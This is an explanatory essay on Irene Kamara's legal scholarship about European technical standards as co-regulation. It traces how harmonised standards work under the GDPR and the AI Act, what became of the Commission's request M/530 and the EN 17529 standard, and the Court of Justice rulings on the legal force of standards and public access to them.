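# Irene Kamara on technical standards as co-regulation, from the GDPR to the AI Act

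## Technical standards in EU law and Kamara's work on them

Technical standards are documents that set out an agreed way to make, test or manage something, such as a pipe fitting, a file format or a company's procedure for keeping data secure. Private organisations write them, largely for the needs of the market, and no one has to follow them, but European Union (EU) law relies on thousands of them. Irene Kamara, a legal scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, studies what role standards can play in laws that protect fundamental rights, and where that role should stop. She focuses mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data.

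The question is difficult because technical standards developed around things that people can measure, such as the force needed to pull the eye off a teddy bear. Whether a company collects more personal data than it needs is a legal judgement, and a committee of industry experts has no mandate from voters to make it. Still, engineers need to know what the law expects of them, and legislators are badly placed to tell them for each new technology.

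### Kamara's work

In *Co-regulation in EU personal data protection*, Kamara (2017) argued that a standard requested by the European Commission is a form of co-regulation, in which public authorities and private bodies share the work of making or enforcing rules. The article began as a talk at a doctoral forum in November 2015, the year the Commission issued its first request for standards based on the right to data protection. Kamara saw two reasons why data protection law might need standards. First, the GDPR is technology-neutral: it imposes duties without naming the technical means, so something else has to supply the detail. Second, supervisory authorities often lack the staff to check every organisation that handles personal data, and a standard could at least give them a first point of reference in an audit.

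Four years later, in *Data Protection Standardisation*, a dissertation for a joint doctorate of Tilburg and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Kamara asked more broadly to what extent standards can supplement EU legislation in protecting the individual's right to data protection. The dissertation sorts standards by what they do for a law and gives as much attention to their limits. *Standardizing Personal Data Protection* (Kamara, 2025), the Oxford University Press book that came out of the same doctoral project, adds a comparison with American privacy law and a chapter on procedural legitimacy, meaning who takes part in standard-setting and how open the process and its results are.

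The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Kamara contributed the chapter *Standards, certificates, registration* (2026) to a commentary on the Act edited by Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues (2026). Her 2017 article predates the Act by seven years, so applying its criteria to AI extends her argument beyond what she wrote at the time.

Kamara is now associate professor at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society, according to Tilburg University. Her lecture slides *Harmonised Standards & Empirically Informed Regulation* (2025) give her earlier title, assistant professor. Before entering academia, she practised as an attorney in Athens. She has been an invited member of the cybersecurity and privacy committee of NEN, the Dutch standards body, and has worked on studies of standards and certification for the Commission's justice department and for ENISA,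 the EU's cybersecurity agency. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC, two of the organisations whose power her work examines, gave her their award for individual researchers. In the 2025 slides, she still warns that technical expertise and "good practices" are "far from neutral contributions" when lawmakers rely on them.

### What counts as a standard, and who writes it

In EU law, "standard" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, where it can refer to almost any common technical practice. The legal definition comes from *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), which organises European standard-setting. Under Article 2, a standard is a technical specification, meaning a document that lays down requirements for a product, process, service or system. A recognised standardisation body must have adopted it for repeated or continuous use, and compliance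 is not compulsory.

The requirement that a standard come from a recognised body excludes many specifications. At the international level, the Regulation recognises only ISO, the IEC and the ITU, the global bodies for general, electrical and telecommunications standards respectively. A specification from the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops the technical rules of the web, is therefore not a standard under the Regulation, even if many websites follow it.

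Article 2, which Eurlexa reproduces, then lists four types of standard. International, European and national standards differ in the level of the body that adopts them. The fourth type, the harmonised standard, is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request so that EU harmonisation legislation can be applied. Such legislation replaces differing national rules with common ones so that goods can circulate. A harmonised standard may therefore look exactly like any other European standard, and differ only in the Commission's request and its later legal use.

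Three private, non-profit organisations make European standards: CEN for most fields, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN is an association of national standards bodies, which came from 33 countries when Kamara wrote in 2017. The experts who draft its standards come through national delegations. Anyone may apply a finished standard, including firms that did not help write it, but they normally have to buy a copy because standards are under copyright.

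### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard starts with the Commission, the EU's executive. It drafts a standardisation request, formerly called a mandate, which describes the policy goal, the legislation concerned, the documents it wants and the deadline. Before adopting the request as a formal decision, the Commission must consult the three organisations and the EU-funded associations that represent consumers, small firms and other interests.

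CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have a month to accept or refuse a request from the Commission. Kamara, following the legal scholar Harm Schepel, describes an accepted request as a contract that binds both sides. Under a 2022 amendment, only representatives of the national standards bodies can vote on whether to accept a request and, later, whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. In a recent example from Kamara's slides, all three organisations accepted the Commission's February 2025 request under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements.

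A technical committee drafts the standard. It submits a work plan for the Commission's approval, and Commission officials may attend its meetings as observers without a vote. The organisations decide what the standard will contain. Article 10 of the Regulation requires the standard to be market-driven, rest on consensus, and take account of the public interest and the policy aims in the request. These requirements can conflict, for instance when the safer solution is more expensive, and the article does not rank them.

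After the organisation has adopted the text, the Commission assesses whether it fulfils the request. Under the Commission's guidance, summarised in Parltrack's *2011/0150(COD) European standardisation*, this assessment is based on the law in question and the terms of the request. If the law changes while the committee is working, the Commission should amend the request, which gives the drafters some protection against new demands at the end. How well the Commission does this job is disputed. In CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, calls for a permanent multidisciplinary team inside the Commission to replace the present system of consultants.

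If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it, but not the full text, in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The European Parliament and national governments have a right to object to a harmonised standard. In her slides, Kamara treats the citation in the Journal as the moment the document becomes a harmonised standard, whereas the definition in Article 2 depends only on the request. The difference matters little because the legal effect begins with the citation in either case.

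That effect is the presumption of conformity, under which a product that meets the cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If a law contains ten requirements and the standard covers six, the manufacturer has to show compliance with the other four in some other way. An authority or a competitor can contest the presumption, but they need access to the standard to do so, which is one reason there have been court cases over access to these texts.

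### A toy as an example

This procedure is based on a model of product law that the EU calls the New Legislative Framework. Legislation sets essential requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. For toys, the law might require only that small parts must not choke a young child. A standard then specifies what size is too small, and how hard and for how long to pull on a teddy bear's eye when testing whether it comes off.

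A manufacturer who builds the bear to the cited standard and passes its tests can sell it across the single market, and the bear is presumed to comply with the law. An inspector who thinks it is dangerous has to explain why, despite the tests. Because the standard is voluntary, another manufacturer may use a new fastening that the standard does not cover. That firm then has to argue from the general wording of the law that its bear complies, which takes more work and has a less certain outcome. Most firms will find it easier to follow the standard.

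The arrangement spares the European Parliament and the member states from debating test methods, and committees can update a standard without a change to the law. More than 3,600 harmonised standards support EU legislation, according to a 2025 Commission text among the papers of the Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's committee on European affairs.

Developing standards is also slow. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which it expects to cut the average development time from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal contains clearer deadlines and would let interim documents support conformity while the full standard is being prepared. It also clarifies when the Commission may fall back on common specifications, which are technical specifications it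 adopts itself when suitable harmonised standards are missing. Other standards organisations could contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised, and dedicated repositories would give free access to standards developed under EU law.

Besides slowness, Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to software as problems with the 2012 Regulation. The new text would repeal that Regulation, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on it. The 2012 procedure applies until a new law replaces it. Lobbying continues, and SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with two other business associations,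 calls for stronger representation of small firms. CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* reports that the Commission is revising the New Legislative Framework in parallel.

### Why the GDPR is different

As EU law does for toys, the AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but once the Official Journal cites them, systems that meet them are presumed to conform with the Act, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

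The GDPR regulates an activity, the processing of personal data, rather than a product. It places its main duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A shop that installs a surveillance camera is a controller, but the company that designed the camera is not, as Kamara points out, because it takes no part in the processing once the camera is running. Because the GDPR has no product to test before sale, it lacks the step at which a toy standard is used.

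Kamara finds only two explicit references to standards in the final text of the GDPR. One lets people use automated means based on technical specifications, such as a browser signal, to object to the processing of their data. Kamara cites this provision as Article 22, but it is Article 21(5) in the published law. The other, Article 43(9), empowers the Commission to lay down technical standards for data protection certification. Parliament's 2014 version also included standards for the information that organisations give to individuals and for the security of health data, among other things. Kamara interprets the removal of these passages as a choice for flexibility, since the Commission and the standards bodies can still start work on subjects that the law does not name.

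That freedom comes without the benefit that makes a toy standard attractive, because under the GDPR an organisation is not presumed to comply with the law just because it follows a standard. Kamara wrote in 2017 that a "presumption of compliance" usually arises when a party applies a standard, but she meant only that others will presume that the party meets the standard's own requirements and will expect those requirements to be lawful. A data protection authority can still disagree on either point.

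## Why a requested standard counts as co-regulation

Using other scholars' definitions, Kamara (2017) classes ordinary European standards as self-regulation but argues that a standard requested by the Commission is co-regulation. Her argument concerns who writes the rules and who supervises the writing. It does not depend on a presumption of conformity, which a firm does not get by following a data protection standard.

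### Public oversight as the dividing line

Kamara takes her definition of self-regulation from the legal scholar Julia Black, who in 1996 described it as a group jointly making rules for its own members and for outsiders who accept its authority. The outsiders matter because a CEN committee on air quality writes standards for them as well as for its own members.

Black also sorted self-regulation by its relation to the state. It is voluntary if the state stays out, coerced if the state pressures the group to act, and sanctioned if the group's rules need the state's approval. Kamara considers the voluntary and sanctioned forms the relevant ones for data protection standards.

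Kamara's account of co-regulation draws on two sources. Hirsch (2011), in *The Law and Policy of Online Privacy*, proposed co-regulation to American readers as a way out of a stalled debate between government regulation and the market, and examined the statutes through which EU member states had tried it. He defines it as government and industry sharing responsibility for drafting and enforcing the rules. Rolf Weber, writing in 2010 about connected devices, described a legislature that sets the general framework and a government that stays involved, at least by monitoring whether the private initiative meets its goals. Weber's definition is broader, since it would include cases where the government monitors the rules but doesn't help draft them.

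Kamara distinguishes co-regulation from self-regulation by public oversight, which co-regulation has in varying degrees and self-regulation lacks. She argues that the difference matters in practice because industry rules adapt quickly and firms accept them readily, but they tend to be more lenient than government requirements, and consumers and small firms may lose out.

The distinction is not entirely clear, because Black's sanctioned form also involves a public authority. Kamara places co-regulation among several models between purely private rules and state approval. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw describes a similar range, from rules private to a firm or group to rules approved by a minister or independent public authority. In between, representatives of the public interest may take part in the decision without determining it, which is close to the Commission's position in a standards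 committee.

### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the GDPR, which legislators wrote to be technology-neutral. Such a law has to stay abstract, and Kamara illustrates why with the anonymisation of data from connected household devices. If the law prescribed one technique and researchers later found it weak, companies could comply while leaving people exposed until the legislature amended the law. If it banned a technique because of a security flaw, engineers might repair the flaw and make the ban pointless. Legislatures work too slowly to keep correcting such details, and if the law did change as fast as technology, nobody could form stable expectations of what it required.

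Kamara therefore agrees with the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops that law should regulate the effects of a technology and perhaps its functions, but not the technology itself. She adds, however, that legislators cannot always foresee effects either. Her example is the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, which was written before the arrival of self-driving cars and wearable devices that record images and sound.

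Yet the GDPR also contains duties about design. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires the controller to take appropriate technical and organisational measures, both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. It gives pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes) as an example of a measure, and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary) as an example of a principle to put into effect. An engineer designing a smartphone-operated door lock still does not know which measures would be enough. The right to data portability in Article 20 leaves a similar gap. People can obtain their data in a machine-readable format, but the final text dropped the Commission's power, included in the 2012 proposal, to specify the format.

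FPF's *CPDP2021 Event Recap* (2021) summarizes a conference panel at which Amelia Andersdotter, a former member of the European Parliament, recalled that a 1999 directive on radio equipment made data protection an essential requirement. Nobody ever specified what the requirement meant, so companies could not assess whether their products met it.

Kamara's other reason for wanting standards is that supervisory authorities are short of staff, but she adds in a footnote that a standard can help an auditor only if it is in line with the law.

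Data protection law could use standards, but that doesn't settle what kind of regulation they are, since a purely private standard could also fill the gaps in Article 25. Kamara argues that an ordinary European standard is collective self-regulation because the process is market-driven, compliance is voluntary, and any outside firm that adopts the standard indirectly accepts the authority of the body that wrote it. When the Commission requests a standard, a public authority starts the work, sets its goals and follows its progress, while the standardisation organisations still decide the content. Kamara concludes that the resulting standard fits the description of co-regulation because public and private bodies both have a share in the regulation.

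### Whether observation is enough

How convincing this is depends on how large the Commission's share is, and during the drafting it is small. The Commission's official attends but has no vote, and so could not stop a committee from agreeing on a weak requirement. That is enough for Weber, who asks only for monitoring. Hirsch's definition is harder to meet, because the Commission writes the request and not the standard, and there is little enforcement to share when compliance is voluntary.

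The Commission has more influence before and after the drafting. It sets the aims at the start, and at the end it assesses with the standardisation organisation whether the finished standard complies with the request, according to ENISA's *Guidance and gaps analysis for European standardisation* (2018), to which Kamara contributed. This final assessment makes the procedure look much like sanctioned self-regulation, where the state's approval also comes last. But in sanctioned self-regulation a private group can choose the problem and write its rules before the state accepts or rejects them, whereas here the Commission chooses the problem and states the aim before drafting begins. Observation alone would probably not justify the label of co-regulation. Together with the request, the approved work plan and the final assessment, it makes a reasonable case, although that case depends largely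 on who took the initiative.

The European Parliament, Council and Commission defined co-regulation more narrowly in their *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), as a legislative act entrusting recognised private parties with attaining objectives set by the legislature. Verbruggen (2017), in *Private Regulation in EU Better Regulation*, reports a suggestion that the institutions modelled this definition on the New Approach, the 1980s forerunner of today's product law. A toy standard fits the definition well, but a privacy standard requested in 2015 does not, because the Commission made the request by an implementing decision, and neither the 1995 Directive nor the GDPR entrusted standards bodies with working out data protection by design.

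This mismatch does not refute Kamara, because she uses the wider scholarly sense of the term and quotes a looser Commission description from 2001. Verbruggen calls the 2003 definition "rather particular" and notes that it differs from how others have understood co-regulation. Co-regulation was also rare in practice. Verbruggen cites a count by Andrea Renda in which only six of the first 70 impact assessments that Commission departments completed between 2003 and 2005 considered it as an option.

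In another clause of the agreement, the European Parliament, Council and Commission ruled out co-regulation and self-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". This clause is awkward for the 2015 request, which rested expressly on a fundamental right. One possible answer is that a voluntary standard leaves every legal duty in place, so private bodies never gain control over the right. That answer holds only as long as courts and authorities, not the standard's drafters, decide what the right requires. When the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2003 agreement, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal's provisions on self-regulation and co-regulation lacked safeguards for fundamental rights.

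### The 2015 request

Kamara examines request M/530, which the Commission adopted on 20 January 2015, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR. The Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for one or more European standards on managing privacy in the design and production of security technologies. It also asked for practical guidance for manufacturers and service providers, with templates and descriptions of roles, tasks and documentation.

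ENISA records that the Commission's home affairs department prepared the text after consulting the information security industry and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Consumer representatives from ANEC also contributed. OpenForum Europe complained in its *OFE Comment on the Draft standardisation request* that the Commission had published its draft in May 2014 without consulting the forum it had set up in 2012 for advice on digital standards. The draft did not mention the World Wide Web Consortium or other global bodies already working on privacy.

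Kamara identifies five elements of M/530 that mark it as co-regulation: the initiator, the degree of regulatory involvement, the relation to legislation, the target audience and the function of the standards. A public authority, rather than the industry, initiated it. The Commission set specific goals for these standards and followed the drafting as an observer, which went beyond endorsing standards in general.

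The Commission issued M/530 in support of the 1995 Directive, but it also referred to its proposal for the GDPR, to the EU treaty, and to Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data. M/530 was the first request based on that right, but ENISA lists an earlier one about data protection, M/289, issued in 1999 in support of the same Directive. The EU did not proclaim the Charter until 2000.

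The target audience matters because the Commission was trying to reach manufacturers, whom the law did not bind. The shop with the surveillance camera, as the controller, bears the duty of data protection by design. Suppose a customer asks for the footage that shows her, or the shop has to delete recordings it no longer needs. The shop can do this easily only if the system can export a single person's footage and erase old files on schedule. The manufacturer decided, perhaps years earlier, whether the system could do either. Kamara calls it a paradox that the person responsible for meeting the obligation depends heavily on someone who is not subject to it. The Commission acknowledged the problem in the request, writing that suppliers bear some responsibility "from a societal and ethical point of view".

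The standards were to be voluntary tools that manufacturers and service providers could use to show controllers that they had designed their products with data protection in mind. A shop choosing between two cameras could then prefer the one built to the standard, so the buyer's legal duty would put commercial pressure on the seller. This works only if buyers ask for the standard rather than choosing by price, because the manufacturer has no legal reason to follow it.

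### Kamara's criticisms and lessons

Kamara approves of the idea behind M/530 more than of its execution. She first objects that the Commission wrote "privacy by design", when the GDPR's term is "data protection by design". Privacy and data protection are separate rights under Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, and only data protection by design is a legal obligation. The timing was also poor, since the request refers confusingly to both a directive that was about to be repealed and a regulation that was not yet final.

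Her remaining objection is that privacy by design was not a suitable subject for a standard, because the concept was not yet settled and had no widely accepted implementation. Three years later, ENISA found that standardisation work still had not clearly explained the concept or how to implement it. This objection is hard to reconcile with the rest of her argument. Kamara wants standards because Article 25 is too abstract for engineers, but if nobody agrees on what it requires in practice, a standards committee has no established practice to write down. The committee has to decide what the article means, and public oversight matters most for that kind of choice.

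Kamara still draws a hopeful lesson from M/530, that standards can include technical requirements that a technology-neutral law cannot. But because the process is market-driven, the results may favour the groups that take part, so she considers regulatory oversight necessary to protect the people whose data is at stake. She does not want supervisors to take over the content of the standards, because that would end the independence of the standardisation organisations.

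Under M/530, the Commission did the overseeing, not the independent authorities that enforce data protection law. In her slides for a September 2017 workshop, *Interplay between standardisation and the General Data Protection Regulation*, Kamara (2017) called for data protection authorities and experts to be involved. She also warned against treating data protection as only a matter of data security.

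Standards are also not law and cannot replace it. Each one has a narrow scope, so a controller cannot rely on standards alone to comply with the GDPR. For example, a shop whose camera meets a design standard still needs a lawful reason to film its customers.

### What the request produced

The three organisations accepted the request but did not carry it out together. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint working group in 2015. ETSI took part at first, then moved its share of the work to its own cybersecurity committee, where it prepared documents on subjects such as identity management and encryption. ENISA cites the split as evidence that the organisations have trouble agreeing on what to standardise and in what order.

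The work took far longer than planned. Guarino (2017), who chaired the committee then responsible, gave the deadline as January 2019 in *New CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees for Infosec and Data Protection Standardization (TC8)*, and the usual development time of a European standard as about 27 months. The committee had first met only in July 2017. CEN approved the main standard, EN 17529, in December 2021 and published it in May 2022, more than seven years after the request and over three years late. Kamara had expected standards to develop faster than legislation, but Parliament and the Council adopted the GDPR six years before CEN published this standard on one of its articles.

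The foreword and contents of EN 17529, CEN-CENELEC's *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2022), show that the drafters went beyond the Commission's request for a standard on security technologies and wrote one for all sectors. The 62-page standard sets requirements for how manufacturers develop their products and for what those products must be able to do. These capabilities include giving access to data, producing a copy, erasing it and limiting how long a system stores it, all of which the shop needed from its camera.

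Some of Kamara's criticisms lost their force as the standard was developed. The drafters could work from the final GDPR, and an annex relates the standard to the GDPR's rules on data protection by design and by default. But the standard's title still joins "data protection" and "privacy".

Manufacturers apply EN 17529, *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2022), by determining their own level of achievement and issuing a statement, so buyers have only the manufacturer's word, in a structured form. The catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation for the standard, which suggests that it is not a harmonised standard and gives manufacturers no legal presumption. Kamara quotes a later warning by Hirsch that self-regulation will not attract enough firms if it cannot guarantee legal compliance. Hirsch was writing about pure self-regulation,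 but firms have just as little incentive here, despite the public request.

CEN-CENELEC's *Discover new EN 17529 on data protection and privacy by design* (2022) called the standard "a perfect example" of European standards that address European values alongside international ones. Two technical reports followed, containing recommendations rather than requirements. One covers biometric access control, including facial recognition at entrances. The other, CEN-CENELEC's *Data protection and privacy by design and by default* (2023), applies EN 17529 to video surveillance, covering cameras, the software that manages them and the storage of footage. It gave camera manufacturers guidance written for them, eight years after the Commission identified the problem.

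A revision of the standard has been under way since April 2026, according to *Data protection and privacy by design and by default*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The revision is meant to ensure that the standard accurately reflects all relevant GDPR requirements, and to provide the basis for a GDPR certification scheme. With certification, buyers would not have to rely only on the manufacturer's own declaration.

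## What standards can do for a law, and their limits

EN 17529 supports the GDPR in one way, by helping manufacturers build products that let their customers comply. In the dissertation, Kamara looks for all the ways standards could support data protection law and sorts them by timing, audience and how necessary they are to the law.

### Before and after a law

Some standards exist before a law and influence what it says. Kamara calls this the pre-law function, citing the reform of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's 2002 law on privacy in electronic communications. Most of the functions she identifies are post-law, meaning that a standard helps people carry out legislation that already exists.

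Post-law standards differ in whom they serve. Those for regulated parties address controllers and processors (firms that handle data on a controller's behalf). The GDPR requires both to take security measures "appropriate" to the risk. A hospital might need to encrypt its patient records and log everyone who opens them, while a bakery with a mailing list might manage with a good password and a recent backup. A standard can supply the steps the law leaves out by setting out how to grade the risk and which measures suit each grade. Kamara connects this function with accountability, the GDPR principle that controllers must be able to demonstrate their compliance. Kamara's 2025 book
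 calls the same group standards for legal compliance.

Standards for beneficiaries serve the people the law protects. A common format for browser signals, for example, could let someone refuse tracking once instead of clicking through a banner on every website.

Kamara calls the remaining group meta-rules and, in slides from 2025, credits the term to Parker and Binns. These standards concern how the law itself works, and the dissertation's example is certification under the GDPR. Suppose one certification body inspects a company's premises before awarding a privacy seal, while another only reads a questionnaire. Customers cannot tell from the seals how thoroughly each company was checked. Common criteria would give private certifiers and the public authorities that supervise them the same requirements.

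Kamara also distinguishes standards that facilitate from standards that enable. A facilitating standard helps people reach the law's goal, though they could reach it without the standard. An enabling standard is necessary, usually because the duty has a strong technical component, as with encryption and pseudonymisation. Which kind a standard is depends on what counts as reaching the goal. A competent company can encrypt its files without a standard, but neither the company nor an inspector could easily tell whether the encryption was strong enough. A tracking signal seems a clearer case of enabling, since a website cannot read the signal unless its programmers and the browser's makers use the same format.

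The 2025 slides, drawing on the book, list the kinds of expert knowledge that standards contribute, including definitions, controls that an auditor can check, benchmarks for supervisory authorities and the interpretation of legal principles. Interpretation is the most delicate of these, since it is closer to a court's work than to an engineer's.

### A refusal that websites can ignore

A tracking signal is technically simple. Whenever a browser requests a page, it also sends a short line of text, in an agreed format, which means that the user does not want to be tracked. The website's server may then switch off tracking or discard the line and carry on tracking, depending on how the site's owner has programmed it.

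A standard can set the format of a message that communicates a person's preference, but it can't guarantee the response, because compliance is voluntary. Kamara therefore concludes that such a standard cannot empower people unless it can be enforced technically or legally. This is roughly what happened to Do Not Track, the best-known signal of this kind, which major browsers offered but most websites ignored.

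A browser could enforce the signal technically by blocking the tracking code itself instead of asking the site to refrain, or the law could require websites to respect the signal. The GDPR partly does the latter by giving people a right to object by automated means, but Article 21(5) doesn't specify a signal that every site must recognise. A company has its own reasons to use a security standard, such as avoiding a breach or a fine. It has much less reason to adopt a standard that leaves it with less data, so the voluntary nature of standards hurts beneficiaries most.

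### Limits of scope and legitimacy

Kamara argues in her dissertation that standards may reach "peripheral components of a processing operation" rather than its core, because standards and data protection law differ in what they regulate. This may be true even of a standard that everyone follows. For example, a shop whose camera is built to a standard still needs a lawful reason to film.

International standards fit EU law even less well. According to Kamara's slides, ISO and IEC drafters do not aim to cover the requirements of a particular EU law, even when they mention it in an annex. The standards' terms and scope differ from the law's, so a company that follows an international standard carefully may still miss some of its legal duties.

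Kamara also sees a risk that lawmakers will in effect hand public powers to the private bodies that write the standards. The size of the risk depends on the procedure, because a public regulator has more influence when it develops a standard jointly with a standards body than when a committee works alone. It also depends on how EU law later uses the standard.

Kamara's book groups the procedural problems under transparency, representation and accessibility. In a 2015 guide for policymakers, which Kamara quotes, ISO and the IEC wrote that their standards already have the "buy-in" of a wide range of stakeholders. Ten years later, however, in a consultation text that also appears in the slides, the Commission acknowledged that small firms, civil society and academia lack financial support and incentives to take part in the European system, and that the problem is worst in complex technical fields.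 The remedies under discussion included voting rights for consumers and small firms and a guaranteed minimum share for particular interests. Participation and openness are also in dispute for AI standards, and the European Ombudsman urges the Commission to act in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

In *European cybersecurity standardisation* (2024), Kamara argues that standards can help build Europe's resilience to cyberattacks only if the standardisation process is inclusive and open, and that this requires CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to work together. She considers cooperation necessary because of the nature of cybersecurity as a field and because standardisation now affects matters of societal interest and fundamental rights. The split over M/530 suggests a practical reason as well, since a consumer group with only one expert available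 will struggle to follow two committees.

### How voluntary standards become binding

The remaining limit Kamara describes is that a voluntary standard can become mandatory in practice. She illustrates this with rulings of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

The earliest case, from 2012, concerned copper pipe fittings. DVGW, a private German association for the gas and water industry, certified fittings against its own specification. It reassessed a fitting made by the Italian firm Fra.bo and then rejected it, having added a 3,000-hour test to the specification in the meantime. It also refused to accept a report from a laboratory it had not accredited. Fra.bo complained that this violated the free movement of goods. DVGW replied that, as a private association, it was not bound by the rules on free movement.

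The Court looked at what DVGW could do in practice. German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant. An alternative way to prove compliance was too cumbersome and expensive to be of much use, and virtually all German consumers bought certified fittings, according to the European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012). DVGW therefore "in reality holds the power to regulate the entry into the German market", and the rules on free movement applied to it. Kamara calls this "de facto mandatory". However, DVGW's specification was not a harmonised standard, so the case is evidence of how much power a private rule can acquire but does not settle what status harmonised standards have in EU law.

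The Court took up that question in a dispute over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, the building became unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. An Irish court traced the damage to pyrite, a mineral containing sulphur, and found that the stone failed the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly on its sulphur content. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a document written by a private body.

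In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court answered that it could. It held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it, because the standard then determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity. Manufacturers may prove compliance by other means, but the Court held that the standard still has legal effects. One is that it binds member states, which may not impose extra requirements on products that meet it.

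The Court also described the making of a harmonised standard as "initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission". It pointed to the work programme that the Commission had to accept, the progress reports with the latest drafts, and the final check before publication. Kamara called a requested standard co-regulation for much the same reasons, although the Court's wording suggests the Commission has more power than an observer without a vote. The ruling does not cover every requested standard. EN 17529, for example, appears to have no citation in the Official Journal, and without one the Court's reasoning would not make it part of EU law.

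In the slides, Kamara quotes the judgment correctly but summarises one part too broadly, as meaning that a harmonised standard does not bind national courts in private disputes. The cited paragraph is only about evidence. It says that the standard did not bind the Irish courts on which tests could prove that the stone was faulty, or when those tests had to be done. The Irish court had judged the stone against the standard.

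The Court heard a case about cigarettes in which legislation made the use of standards compulsory. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking wanted a different method, known as Canadian Intense. It argued that the ISO tests did not show what filter cigarettes really emit when people smoke them. The Official Journal had never published the ISO standards.

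The Court upheld the directive in 2022. According to its press release, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the ISO standards bound manufacturers, who could get the official text through national standards bodies, but did not bind the general public unless published in the Official Journal. Kamara's slides include only the point about the public, which makes the standards seem weaker than they were. The Court also held that the tobacco industry's role in determining the ISO methods did not by itself make the directive invalid under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. People who object to industry's influence on a committee may have more success changing the procedure than challenging the result in court.

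### Who may read a standard

Once a standard has legal effects, people need to be able to read it, but standards bodies sell their texts. In 2018 two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, citing an exception protecting commercial interests, including intellectual property. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the refusal. According to the article *Is it really all about the money*, the Court of Justice had "somewhat conveniently" sidestepped the question of public availability until this case.

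On appeal in 2024, the Court of Justice sided with the campaigners, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. As Kamara summarises its reasoning, nobody can challenge a presumption of conformity without access to the standard behind it, the Commission plays a central role in the system, and openness makes the administration more accountable to citizens. Kamara adds that the Court called the standards "manifestly" mandatory, but this fits only the nickel test, which EU chemicals law requires firms to use. The toy standards were voluntary, as standards usually are.

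The cigarette case returned to the Court of Justice after a Dutch court ruled that the ISO standards did not bind the foundation, and that their method conflicted with the directive because it took too little account of the part of the filter that smokers cover. In April 2026, the Court of Justice disagreed about the binding effect. According to its press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), people in the foundation's position must have free access to the standards, at the EU's expense. But the foundation had already seen the official text, and under the ruling in *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), individuals who have had access cannot use the lack of publication to insist on another method.

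The judgment supersedes the position in Kamara's November 2025 slides that standards bind the public only after publication in the Official Journal. A standard now also binds someone who has read its official text. The foundation established a right to read the standards free of charge but lost its argument that it could ignore them. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment, noting that the Court again did not rule on whether copyright covers standards and left existing protection in place.

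In a further case, *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), the two organisations ask the General Court to annul a September 2024 Commission decision to grant access to standards, some of which belong to them. They sued in December 2024, arguing that no overriding public interest justified disclosure, that the Commission should have consulted them, and that it owed them fair compensation for the loss of their intellectual property. The case was pending when Kamara presented it in November 2025, and the General Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Both sides could cite the April judgment, which requires free access but makes the EU pay for it. However, that judgment concerned standards that a directive had made compulsory, so the General Court could still treat harmonised standards differently.

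### Legal force and public safeguards

After these rulings, standards are still voluntary for a toy manufacturer, but not for a cigarette maker or a national government. This makes co-regulation harder to defend, since for Kamara it depends on public oversight. Light oversight is easier to accept when everyone is free to disregard a standard than when a committee's text determines who can sell a product across the single market.

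In the 2025 slides, Kamara warns of the "juridification" of standards, a term she takes from Schepel, meaning that standards take on the character of law. She objects that this is happening without the usual safeguards, such as liability. If a product is defective because its manufacturer relied on a bad standard, an injured customer can sue the manufacturer, but the organisation that wrote the standard is not liable and so has less reason to be careful.

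Kamara also warns that there is no judicial review. This is too strong if she means that courts have no role, because *James Elliott* gave the Court of Justice jurisdiction to interpret harmonised standards. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expects the judgment to involve the European courts more deeply in technical standardisation. But the Irish court had asked only about interpretation, so the judgment did not establish that someone harmed by a badly drafted standard could have it annulled.

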